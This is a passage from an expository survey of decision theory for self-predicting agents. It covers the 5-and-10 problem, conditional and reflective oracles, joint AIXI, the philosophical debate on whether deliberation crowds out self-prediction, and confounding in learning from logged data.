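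Natural uncertainty has the same limitation as the proposal to keep every probability above ε, because the bets about an action stay void until some agent takes it. Garrabrant agreed after his 2020 talk that adding an exploration rule is "pretty awful", but called it the best remedy so far. He had also objected in his 2017 post that a random action can have different consequences from a deliberate one, for instance when someone else is trying to predict the agent.

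## Conditional oracles

Garrabrant's agent learns what the ten-dollar bill is worth by sometimes taking a bill it thinks is worse. Jessica Taylor found a way for an EDT agent to value the ten correctly without exploring. The agent consults an idealised device called a *conditional oracle*, whose answers must be the limit of answers that are correct when every action has a positive probability. This is a version of Selten's trembling hand, applied to an agent's beliefs about itself. The method solves the 5-and-10 problem, but it can fail when several programs consult the same oracle.

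### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer, such as whether another program will ever stop. A standard oracle can't correctly answer every question about the programs that use it. If a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1, then outputs 0 when the answer is yes and 1 when the answer is no, either answer is false.

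*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. A *reflective oracle* takes a number *p* and a program, which may call the same oracle. It must answer "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability above *p*, and "no" if the probability is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

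Suppose the contradictory program queries the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. The only consistent answer is a fair coin toss, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

Fallenstein and Taylor's team used reflective oracles to define CDT agents that treat other agents as ordinary parts of the world rather than as special "players". No computer could implement such an oracle exactly. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, however: a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though it may never be able to confirm that they have. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*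 (2025), this makes reflective oracles at least distantly plausible as a model of real reasoning, but the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify.

### Comparing conditional probabilities

An EDT agent needs to compare what would happen given one action with what would happen given another. Taylor's conditional oracle takes four programs, *m*₁, *n*₁, *m*₂ and *n*₂, each of which always stops and outputs 0 or 1. It reports which of these is larger:

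$$P(m_1=1\mid n_1=1)\quad\text{or}\quad P(m_2=1\mid n_2=1)$$

The oracle answers 1 if the first is larger and 0 if the second is. The four programs may themselves consult the oracle.

In the 5-and-10 problem, let *A* be the agent's program, which outputs 1 to take the ten and 0 to take the five. Let *U* be a program that represents the whole situation, including the agent, and outputs the agent's utility. *U* outputs 1 if the agent takes the ten. Taking the five is worth one half, but outputs must be 0 or 1, so *U* tosses a coin in that case. The agent asks whether *U* = 1 is more probable given *A* = 1 or given *A* = 0. It takes the ten if the answer is *A* = 1 and the five if the answer is *A* = 0.

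Because answers can be random, Taylor works with a probability distribution *Q* over conditional oracles. Every program uses the same oracle, drawn from *Q*. Taylor considers only a finite set of programs, so the number of possible oracles is also finite. With three programs, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible questions and 2⁸¹ ways to answer them all.

The next step is to say when the answers are accurate. *Q* *weakly leads to* another distribution *Q′* if the answers under *Q′* correctly describe how the programs behave under *Q*. To avoid dividing by zero, Taylor multiplies both sides of the comparison by the probabilities of the two conditions. The answer under *Q′* must be 1, with certainty, whenever

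$$P_Q(m_1\text{ and }n_1)\,P_Q(n_2)\;>\;P_Q(m_2\text{ and }n_2)\,P_Q(n_1)$$

where each letter now stands for the event that the program outputs 1. If the inequality points the other way, the answer must be 0. If the two sides are equal, any answer is allowed.

If an oracle counts as accurate whenever its distribution weakly leads to itself, the agent can still take the five. When the agent is certain to take the five, the probability of taking the ten is zero, so both sides of the comparison are zero and the oracle can report that the five is better. The agent then takes the five, and the distribution is consistent with itself. An EDT agent that uses an ordinary reflective oracle has the same problem. That oracle must give the correct probability of each output, but these probabilities don't determine what would follow from an output that never occurs.

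The chicken rule doesn't carry over to this setting. Suppose a program takes the ten if and only if its probability of taking the ten is exactly zero. The program would then take the ten for certain if that probability were zero and never take it otherwise, so no oracle could reliably tell the program whether the probability is zero.

### Approaching zero from above

Taylor solves this by looking at nearby distributions in which both actions have positive probability. A distribution over conditional oracles is *fully mixed* if it gives every possible oracle a positive probability. Some oracles lead the agent to take the ten and others the five, so under a fully mixed distribution the agent takes each bill with positive probability.

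The stricter condition is called *leads to*. *Q* leads to *Q′* if some sequence of fully mixed distributions *Q*₁, *Q*₂, … approaches *Q*, some sequence of distributions *Q*₁′, *Q*₂′, … approaches *Q′*, and each *Qᵢ* weakly leads to *Qᵢ′*. (Taylor also allows *Q′* to be a weighted average of several such limits, which the existence proof below requires.) A distribution is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

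The two conditions differ only when the agent is certain of its action:

| Probability of taking the ten under *Q* | Bill favoured, if *Q* weakly leads to *Q′* | Bill favoured, if *Q* leads to *Q′* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | Ten |
| Between 0 and 1 | Ten | Ten |
| 1 | Either | Ten |

Under the stricter condition, the only distribution that leads to itself is one in which the agent always takes the ten. The proof has four steps:

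1. Let *Q* be any reflective distribution. By definition, there are fully mixed distributions *Qᵢ* that approach *Q*, and accurate answers to them, *Qᵢ′*, that also approach *Q*.
2. Under each *Qᵢ*, the agent takes both bills with positive probability, so both conditional probabilities exist. They are also correct, because *U* is the actual program for the situation. The probability that *U* = 1 is 1 given the ten and one half given the five.
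3. Since 1 is greater than one half, the oracle must favour the ten with certainty under each *Qᵢ′*.
4. If the probability of an answer is 1 at every stage, it is 1 in the limit. The oracle therefore favours the ten with certainty under *Q*, and the agent takes it. (If *Q* is an average of several limits, the argument applies to each of them.)

Unlike an agent that uses epsilon-exploration, this agent never actually takes the five. It does so only under nearby distributions, which are not reflective because accurate oracle answers would make it always take the ten. Taylor suggests that the theory's counterfactuals, if it has any, are these nearby distributions.

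The proof is useful only if a reflective distribution exists, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that one does. The theorem applies to any rule that assigns each point in a closed, bounded, convex region a set of points in the same region. If every set is non-empty and convex, and the rule is closed under limits, at least one point belongs to the set assigned to it.

Here, the points are distributions over oracles, and the rule assigns to *Q* every distribution that *Q* leads to. We show that this set is never empty by mixing *Q* with a shrinking share of a fully mixed distribution, finding accurate answers at each stage and taking a limit. The sets are convex because Taylor included weighted averages. A point that belongs to its own set is a reflective distribution, meaning one that leads to itself. The theorem doesn't show how to find a reflective distribution, and there may be several,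 some of them bad.

### A threat that nobody carries out

An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle a single question. For three actions, Taylor split the agent into two sub-agents. One either takes the first action or lets the other choose between the remaining two. Taylor initially thought fully mixed distributions would make this arrangement safe, but later found a counterexample.

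In the counterexample, the first sub-agent can quit, which gives a utility of 0, or pass control to the second, which can then choose a utility of 1/2 or 1. Both sub-agents want the same thing, so the first should pass and the second choose 1. Yet there is a reflective distribution in which the first always passes and the second always chooses 1/2.

The following nearby distribution shows how this can happen. The second sub-agent's program has an output even when the first sub-agent quits, but the output then has no effect.

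| | Second chooses ½ | Second chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First passes | 0.9898 | 0.0001 |
| First quits | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

When the second sub-agent chooses 1, the first quits about 99% of the time, so the expected utility given that choice is about 0.01. The expected utility given a choice of one half is about 0.5. An accurate oracle's answer must therefore be one half for the second sub-agent and pass for the first, since passing is worth about 0.5 and quitting is worth 0.

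If we replace 0.01 with ε and 0.0001 with ε² and let ε shrink to zero, the probability that the first sub-agent quits also goes to zero, but the oracle's advice stays the same at every stage. In the limit, the second sub-agent gives up half the available utility because of a threat that has probability zero and that the first would have no reason to carry out.

The threat works because both sub-agents use the same oracle, so their mistakes can be correlated. In Selten's construction, players make mistakes independently. If the first sub-agent quit 1% of the time whatever the second did, choosing 1 would be worth 0.99, and the second would choose it. The bad outcome isn't even a Nash equilibrium, since the second sub-agent could double the utility by changing only its own choice.

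In this example, the second sub-agent would also choose correctly if it considered that it had received control, because choosing 1 after the first has passed always gives 1. But this doesn't help if the two sub-agents move at the same time. Taylor suggests avoiding the split by building an oracle that can give more than two answers, but still considers such threats a serious problem for sequences of decisions and for games in which all players have the same payoffs.

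### Several agents, one oracle

Appel analyses games between several agents of this kind. Because the agents share an oracle, their moves can have any joint distribution. Appel proves that a distribution giving every outcome positive probability can be an equilibrium if and only if each player is indifferent between all its moves. If one move had a higher conditional expected utility, the oracle would have to recommend it with certainty, so the other moves would have probability zero. If a player is indifferent, the oracle may give any answer, including the random ones that produce the distribution.

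In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In one equilibrium of Appel's kind, both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the other two outcomes has probability 1/8. Whichever move a player makes, the other makes the same move three quarters of the time. Cooperating therefore has an expected value of 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, and defecting has an expected value of 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.5.

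Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are also possible equilibria. In each, some outcomes have probability zero, so whether it is an equilibrium depends on the nearby distributions used to approach it. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if joint defections are more common in those distributions than defections by one player alone. Defecting is then worth less than 2, because when one player defects, the other usually does too. Mutual defection is an equilibrium if lone cooperation is more common than joint cooperation, since cooperating is then worth less than 1. Both patterns satisfy the definition of a reflective distribution.

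The agents also miss some good outcomes. In a version of Chicken, swerving always gives a driver 4. Going straight gives 5 if the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash. If both drivers must go straight independently with the same probability, they do best at 10%, averaging 4.05 each. But going straight would then average 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, more than the 4 from swerving, so the oracle would have to recommend it every time. Appel finds a range of equilibria in which each driver averages 4, as well as the two in which one swerves and the other goes straight.

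An earlier attempt to combine EDT with trembles had run into the threat problem. At a workshop in May 2015, Taylor and five others defined an *evidential equilibrium* as a limit of distributions in which each player does nearly as well as possible by EDT's standards. *MIRIx Stanford report* describes mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as one such equilibrium.

A commenter on the report objected that almost anything might satisfy the definition. For each move a player could switch to, the definition only requires that the other player have *some* response that would leave the first player no better off. The nearby distributions can make that response almost certain whenever the first player switches, even if the other player has no reason to choose it. The person who replied agreed that the definition was probably wrong and proposed a replacement, but later rejected that too. In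 Taylor's three-action example, quitting is likewise the response that makes choosing 1 look bad.

### Joint AIXI

Other recent theories avoid zero probabilities by giving every action a positive probability from the start. AIXI, the idealised agent mentioned earlier, predicts only its observations and rewards, and treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called *joint AIXI*, which uses one distribution to predict both its actions and what it observes:

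$$\xi(h)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h)$$

Here *h* is a history of actions and observations, the νᵢ are roughly all the distributions that a program can generate, and every weight *wᵢ* is positive. Some program generates each finite history, so every finite history has positive probability and the expected result of every action is always defined.

Even so, the agent's predictions can be poor. Wyeth and Hutter consider a trivial environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the reward always equals the action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this because it gives the environment a fixed positive weight, and the probability it assigns to the correct rewards can never fall below that weight.

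The two agents learn differently because joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world, as EDT does. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, even if it is worse at predicting rewards.

The failure also depends on whether the distribution is *normalised*, meaning that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. They can add up to less because some programs stop producing output. Normalising the distribution divides each probability by their total. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI with a normalised distribution learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

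This result shows where the missing probability goes in the copying environment. If joint AIXI gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.099 to the history ending there, normalisation raises the correct reward's probability to 0.9/0.901, or about 0.999. Since the normalised probability of the correct reward approaches 1, the wrong reward's probability must become negligible compared with the correct one's. The agent's lasting doubt is therefore about whether it will receive another reward at all.

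Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses the sequence of actions that causes the failure, and no program could compute that sequence. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so the theorem doesn't show that it would fail in practice. It is not known whether normalisation also works in environments with random outcomes, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. They prefer a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. This version includes its own behaviour among the hypotheses it considers, so there is no reason to treat its actions as chosen by an adversary.

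### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues develop a related theory of *embedded Bayesian agents*. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations. The theory makes two main assumptions:

- **A grain of uncertainty.** The agent gives a positive probability to every finite history and every next action. One hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.
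- **A grain of truth.** The agent gives a positive probability to the universe it actually lives in.

The second assumption is harder to satisfy. The true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs, so adding a hypothesis can change the behaviour that the hypotheses have to include. Reflective oracles avoid this circularity. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative oracle that answers questions about the agents' prediction model. Unlike a reflective oracle, which can assign an arbitrary output to a program that never stops, this oracle ignores such programs. However, it requires all agents to share a prior and limits the number of questions they can ask at each step.

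Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium* in infinitely repeated games where the players know their own payoffs and see every move. In this equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. At any finite time, the agents come within a small error of such an equilibrium.

One of their examples is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy of itself. Otherwise, it thinks the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. With the payoffs above, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Let *mₖ* be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in each of the first *k* rounds if its opponent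 does too. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

If α is 0.2, the agents start by defecting. Once *mₖ* falls to 0.2, this probability is 0.56, and the agents cooperate from then on. But if *mₖ* never falls below 0.3, the probability never exceeds 0.46, and they defect forever. Both patterns are equilibria, and the prior determines which one the agents reach.

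As an agent becomes certain that it will cooperate, its probability of defecting approaches zero, so probabilities conditional on defecting are defined at every finite time but not in the limit. Meulemans and colleagues define them in the limit with a *conditional completion*. They take a sequence of beliefs that satisfy the grain of uncertainty and approach the limiting beliefs, then use the limits of their conditional probabilities. For mutual cooperation, the nearby beliefs can give joint cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and joint defection a probability of ε. The agent then believes that if it defected, the other agent would too, so it expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating.

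Conditional completion resembles Taylor's method, but it doesn't solve the 5-and-10 problem if the agent has to learn what the bills are worth. Taylor's nearby distributions change only the oracle's answers and leave the program *U* as it is, so the ten always pays ten dollars. A conditional completion can also use nearby beliefs with the wrong payoffs. For example, the agent might believe that it takes the five with probability 1 − ε and receives five dollars, and takes the ten with probability ε and receives nothing. As ε shrinks, these beliefs approach the truth, which is that the agent takes the five and receives five dollars. But the completed belief is that the ten pays nothing, so taking the five is an equilibrium.

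Meulemans and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If agents must learn the payoffs, any set of deterministic policies in any environment is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs.

They also define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which all agents use the same distribution *q* over possible universes to judge actions they never take. If ν is the true distribution over an agent's histories, the nearby beliefs must have the form

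$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\nu+\varepsilon\,q$$

In the limit, the agent's conditional beliefs come from ν for actions it takes with positive probability and from *q* for all others. In the repeated games described above, agents that start with identical beliefs eventually behave almost as they would in such an equilibrium. The definition rules out taking the five only for some choices of *q*. If every universe in *q* pays ten dollars for the ten, the agent must take the ten, but a *q* in which the ten usually pays nothing allows it to take the five.

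## Can an agent be certain of what it will not do?

The 5-and-10 problem requires an agent that assigns probability zero to one of its own options. Some philosophers deny that an agent can do this while it is still deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for their view is "deliberation crowds out prediction," meaning that someone who is deciding whether to do something cannot at the same time predict whether they will do it.

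### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions of the view. The *weak thesis* is that an agent, while choosing, gives none of its options a probability of zero or one, and the *strong thesis* is that it gives them no probabilities at all.

The weak thesis is enough to keep the conditional defined, because it keeps the denominator P(*a*) above zero. Sometimes it also makes the estimate correct. Suppose the agent is certain that either it won't take the ten or it will get ten dollars. If it gives taking the ten any positive probability, it must expect ten dollars from taking it. But if it is only 99.9% sure of the either-or statement and gives taking the ten a probability of 0.001, it can consistently expect to get nothing from taking it.

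Under the strong thesis, an agent has no probabilities for its own acts, so the ratio formula has no denominator and gives no value for any option. Rabinowicz suggests that the agent could still have a probability for an outcome given an act, as long as the missing probabilities could be filled in without contradiction. EDT could then still evaluate the options, but this condition allows many false beliefs about the ten.

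The gaps also spread to other events. If the probability of an event *E* depends on whether the agent does *a*, then

$$P(a)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \text{not }a)}{P(E\mid a)-P(E\mid \text{not }a)}$$

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if he goes to Iraq. Suppose the probability that she worries is 0.9 if he chooses Iraq and 0.1 if he chooses Italy. If his overall probability that she will worry is 0.3, his probability of choosing Iraq must be 0.25. Under the strong thesis, he therefore cannot have a probability for her worrying until he has decided.

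### Betting on one's own choice

Wolfgang Spohn argued for the strong thesis in 1977. His first argument assumes that probabilities show themselves in betting. If you would either buy or sell a bet that costs $90 and pays $200 if it rains, your probability of rain is 90/200, or 0.45. Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. An agent has a probability for an act only if it has a *betting rate* for it, meaning a ratio of price to prize at which it would take either side of a bet.
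2. An agent that bets on its own act can win by performing the act.
3. It will therefore accept the bet whenever the net gain (prize minus price) exceeds what it gives up by performing the act.
4. Bets with the same ratio can have different net gains, so the ratio doesn't determine whether the agent accepts.
5. The agent therefore has no betting rate for the act, and no probability.

Suppose an agent expects $5 from taking the five and nothing from taking the ten. If a bet on taking the ten costs $12 and pays $18, the agent should buy it and take the ten, because the net gain of $6 is more than $5. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same ratio of payout to cost, but its net gain of $2 is too small. We can infer from such bets that the agent values the five at $5 more than the ten, but not how likely it thinks it is to take either.

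Rabinowicz objects that step 3 requires the agent to be certain of performing the act once it has bet, which the weak thesis rules out. He finds a repaired version of the argument more convincing: the offer of a bet changes how likely the act is, so the bet can't measure the probability the act had before. But he concludes only that some probabilities are not betting rates. Hájek similarly says he is almost certain to fall asleep tonight, but would be much less certain if a million dollars depended on it. The bet interferes with the event, but that doesn't show he had no probability before anyone offered it.

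Rabinowicz also describes a bet in which the agent agrees to a price *C* and a prize *S* with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell, so the bet gives it no new motive to perform or avoid the act. Buying is worth P(*a*)*S* − *C* on average, and selling is worth *C* − P(*a*)*S*. If the agent judges the deal by its worst case, it accepts only when neither amount is negative, which means that *C*/*S* equals P(*a*). Such complete ignorance is rare, and other rules for choosing under uncertainty can give a different answer.

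Spohn's second argument is based on how an agent decides, not on bets. The agent considers what each act would lead to and how much it would like the result. It doesn't use the probability that it will perform the act, so nobody could infer that probability from its choices or preferences. Spohn concludes that we have no reason to suppose the probability exists.

However, a probability can exist without affecting a choice. Hájek cites Edward Elliott's comparison with preferences about events we can't control, which we have even though they don't affect what we choose. Rabinowicz adds that an agent can use these probabilities to save effort by thinking less about options it is unlikely to take. In the 5-and-10 problem, this habit would be harmful because the agent would neglect the option it has misjudged.

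### When is an act an option?

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that an act is an option only if it is a *serious possibility*, that is, consistent with everything the agent is certain of. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and is certain it won't take the $10. It may be physically able to take the $10, but on this view the $5 is its only option. Although the agent ends up with only $5, Levi would say that it had no decision to make, rather than that it decided badly.

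Levi's weak thesis requires only that every option be a serious possibility, and a serious possibility can have probability zero. For example, the share of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses could fail to settle at one half, though this has probability zero. Levi's version alone therefore does not remove the undefined conditional probability, whereas Rabinowicz's does.

Levi's argument for the strong thesis also uses bets:

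1. Suppose an agent prefers act A to act B, has probabilities for both, and uses them to set fair prices for bets.
2. Someone offers it a bet that pays *S* if it does A. It can now combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet.
3. Doing A and accepting the bet is at least as good as any other combination, at any price up to *S*. The fair price is therefore *S*, and the agent's probability for A is 1.
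4. The agent is then certain that it won't do B, so B is not an option.
5. The same reasoning eliminates every inferior option in every decision, which leaves the principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

Levi thinks that principles of choice must sometimes rule out an available option, so he gives up the assumption that the agent has these probabilities. Steps 1 to 4 also describe how an agent could fall into the 5-and-10 problem. The agent prefers the five because of a false belief, becomes certain of taking it, and no longer counts the ten as an option.

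Rabinowicz rejects step 3. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she might stay in the same lane. Similarly, an agent may be willing to do A and accept the bet, but not to pay *S* for the bet alone. Levi replies that the agent controls both choices, so it has no reason to doubt that it will do A.

Hájek's objection is harder to answer. An agent can doubt its own rationality, and even one that is certain it will choose rationally needs time to work out which option is best. Until then, the inferior options remain possible. A perfect reasoner would see the answer at once and so would not deliberate. Hájek suggests that the slogan for that agent should be "rationality crowds out deliberation".

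### Deciding and forecasting

Hájek also complains that, on the strong thesis, an agent's probabilities vanish when deliberation begins and return when it ends, without any new evidence to justify the change. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it, and then discovers new evidence. While she works out what it means, 75% no longer represents her view, and she doesn't yet have a new figure.

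Their main defence of the thesis is the *transparency* of one's own mind, an idea they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. When asked whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your state of mind. Likewise, when asked what you are going to do, you think about what is worth doing. In one of their examples, a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first. He could predict tomorrow's order from his past ones, but predicting today's that way would mean treating his choice as a fact to discover.

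Liu and Price accept that some machines could deliberate about an action while predicting whether they will take it. In their example, a robot tosses an internal coin to choose its direction, and during the toss it can believe that each result has a 50% chance. Another robot tosses its entire processor, so it can't consider the result until the processor is plugged back in. Whether deliberation excludes prediction therefore depends partly on how the agent works and on what we count as part of it.

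The philosopher James Joyce is one of the best-known critics of the thesis. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that his disagreement with Levi is mostly about words. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent does have probabilities for its own decisions, which rise and fall as each option looks better or worse. These beliefs are self-fulfilling, so they need no support from past behaviour, and the agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Levi's side would call the same states partly formed intentions.

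On Joyce's account, an agent becomes certain of its choice at the end of deliberation, when it no longer needs to compare its options. But the comparison it has already made can still be wrong. Suppose an agent starts with a 0.5 probability of taking each bill and falsely expects to get nothing if it takes the ten. Its probability of taking the ten then falls to 0.1 and later to 0.01. It has learned nothing about the bill, so it still expects to get nothing from taking it, and this estimate is wrong at every stage even though it is always well defined.

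Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes the middle position that deliberation complicates prediction without excluding it. She compares two people who might run a marathon. The first has kept 30% of their past exercise resolutions. The second would certainly train but has only a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first person would be wrong to treat their own training as a lottery, because it is up to them whether they keep training. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds a similar fault in a man who predicts that he will gamble away a windfall, agrees that he could put it to better use, and talks as if the choice were not his.

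Vavova still thinks the statistics matter for planning, as when a smoker arranges support before trying to quit. On this view, an agent's record of always taking the five is no reason to dismiss the ten, though it may be a reason to ask why the agent keeps rejecting it. Vavova suggests that a statistic about one's own choices might be weaker evidence than the same statistic about a lottery, but does not settle the mathematics.

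### Does causal decision theory escape?

CDT scores an act by its effects, so it doesn't need a probability conditional on the act. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

$$U(a)=\sum_K P(K)\,u(a,K)$$

Each *K* is a *dependency hypothesis*, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. Because *K* specifies the result of every act, the utility *u*(*a*, *K*) is defined even if P(*a*) is zero.

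Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to the hypothesis that each bill is worth its face value, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that the ten is worthless. The ten then has an expected value of $9.90, and the five has an expected value of $5. The agent therefore takes the ten, even if it began by feeling mistakenly certain that it would take the five.

If the first hypothesis has a probability of only 0.4, however, taking the ten has an expected value of $4, and the agent takes the five. CDT therefore needs a source of causal knowledge. The agent might read the rules of the game, or watch strangers spend ten-dollar bills and assume that the same would happen to it. If its only evidence is its own record of taking the five, the odds between the two hypotheses never change, as with a log that contains only the first arm. CDT therefore has no advantage over EDT in the unseen-arm problem.

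Hájek argues that CDT sometimes needs probabilities for acts. In a well-known example, Death predicts whether you will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits in that city. His predictions are right 90% of the time. If your probability of going to Aleppo is 0.2, the probability that he is there is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so Aleppo looks safer. But as you become more likely to go to Aleppo, he becomes more likely to be there, and at 0.5 the two cities are equally dangerous.

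A probability of zero causes no difficulty in this calculation. If you are certain to stay in Damascus, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.1, and CDT scores both cities. Having no probability at all would leave the calculation without an answer unless you had some other way to estimate where Death is. The two theories are therefore vulnerable to different things:

| Probability of the act | EDT, using the ratio | EDT, with conditional probability as basic | CDT |
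|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Defined | Defined | Defined |
| Zero | Undefined | Defined, but the ratio does not constrain it | Defined |
| None | Undefined | Defined | May be undefined if the act is evidence about the background facts |

Levi accepts the consequence in the bottom right corner and denies that problems with such predictors are proper decision problems. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) that agents can sometimes break the link between their acts and the background facts by examining their own beliefs and desires as they deliberate. EDT and CDT then agree more often than philosophers had thought. An EDT agent would still need a conditional probability for every act it compares.

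### Programs that can read their own source code

A logically omniscient, deterministic program that knows its own source code and inputs is certain of its action from the start. It therefore violates the weak thesis in every decision, and on Levi's view it never has more than one option. Hájek quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that such an agent doesn't need to deliberate.

A program with limited time can't discover its action by first simulating its entire run, because the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. It can therefore stay uncertain of its action while it is still calculating, unless it finds a shortcut. The proof-searching agent that outputs 5 finds such a shortcut, a proof that settles its action without a full simulation. Limited time allows a program to obey the weak thesis but does not guarantee that it will.

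A programmer can ensure that a program is never correctly certain of its next action by building it like Bob, an agent described in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). Bob does the opposite of whatever a prediction machine shows him, and the paper points out that Bob could also be the machine. The chicken rule uses the same method to stop a sound proof system from proving which action the agent rejects. Levi and Spohn present their theses as truths about rational deliberation in general, but a program satisfies the weak thesis only if its design keeps it from reaching certainty too early.

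Another design would separate forecasting from choosing. Rabinowicz considers a version of the strong thesis on which one part of the mind predicts the agent's acts and another part makes the choice without access to those predictions. Hiding the predictions would not be enough for a program that uses EDT, because the choosing part still needs the expected payoff given that the agent takes the ten. To calculate it, the forecasting part has to divide by the probability of taking the ten, which may be zero.

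Like ordinary AIXI, the forecasting part would have to treat the program's actions as inputs rather than predict them. AIXI therefore satisfies the strong thesis. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions but never rules one out, so it satisfies only the weak thesis.

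## Does an action taken at random show what choosing it would do?

Most of the methods described so far assume that an action has the same results whatever led to it. Importance weighting uses a doctor's past prescriptions to estimate what a drug would do under a new policy, and epsilon-exploration uses random choices to estimate the reward from deliberate ones. If the reason for an action affects the outcome, these estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data about that action.

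### When doctors know more than their records

Suppose a disease is severe in half of a hospital's patients and mild in the rest:

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment | 30% | 90% |
| Recovery without treatment | 10% | 80% |
| Share whom doctors treat | 90% | 10% |

The treatment helps both groups, but the records omit severity. Nine in ten treated patients are severe cases, so treated patients recover 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 36% of the time. One in ten untreated patients is a severe case, so untreated patients recover 73% of the time. The treatment seems to do great harm, yet 60% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, compared with 45% if no one were.

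Doctors treat half of all patients, so poor coverage isn't the problem. Importance weighting estimates the value of treating everyone at 36%, and more records only make that estimate more precise. Pessimism doesn't help either. With 10,000 records of each choice, the lower confidence bounds are 0.35 for treatment and 0.72 for no treatment, so a pessimistic method would treat no one. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends cautious objectives for gaps in coverage and causal adjustment for hidden causes.

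A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the choice and the outcome, as severity does here. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition that rules this problem out, called *no unmeasured confounder*. It has two parts. The records must include every recordable factor that the behaviour policy responded to, and whatever else influenced the choice must be independent of everything that influences the other variables. For a single decision, it follows that

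$$P(\text{recovery}\mid do(\text{treat}))=P(\text{recovery}\mid \text{treated})$$

where *do*(treat) means that someone imposes the treatment regardless of the usual reasons for it. If the hospital recorded severity, the condition would hold. Each treated severe patient would then have a weight of 1/0.9 and each treated mild patient a weight of 10, and the estimate would be the correct 60%.

The hospital can't check the condition from its records. A second hospital would have the same records if all its patients were alike, its doctors decided by coin toss, and the treatment really did cut the recovery rate from 73% to 36%. But the right policy there would be to treat no one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version for Markov decision processes. For any such environment, another one would produce the same records but respond differently to an agent's actions.

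Without the condition, the records still limit what each policy's recovery rate could be. They don't show how the untreated half would have done with treatment, so the rate if everyone were treated could be anywhere from 18% to 68%. If no one were treated, it could be anywhere from 36.5% to 86.5%. These ranges overlap, so the records don't show which policy is better.

*Sensitivity analysis*, as Steier describes it, narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on the influence of hidden factors. Suppose that if all patients were treated, or if none were, the recovery rates of those the doctors actually treated and those they didn't would differ by at most δ. The value of treating everyone is then within δ/2 of 0.36, and the value of treating no one is within δ/2 of 0.73. The apparent ranking is guaranteed to hold only if δ is below 0.37. In this hospital, the true differences are 0.48 with treatment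 and 0.56 without it, so an analyst who thought 0.2 was a generous limit would wrongly trust the ranking. Another approach uses a recorded stand-in for the hidden cause, such as a patient's other illnesses as a sign of frailty.

### What a random trial leaves out

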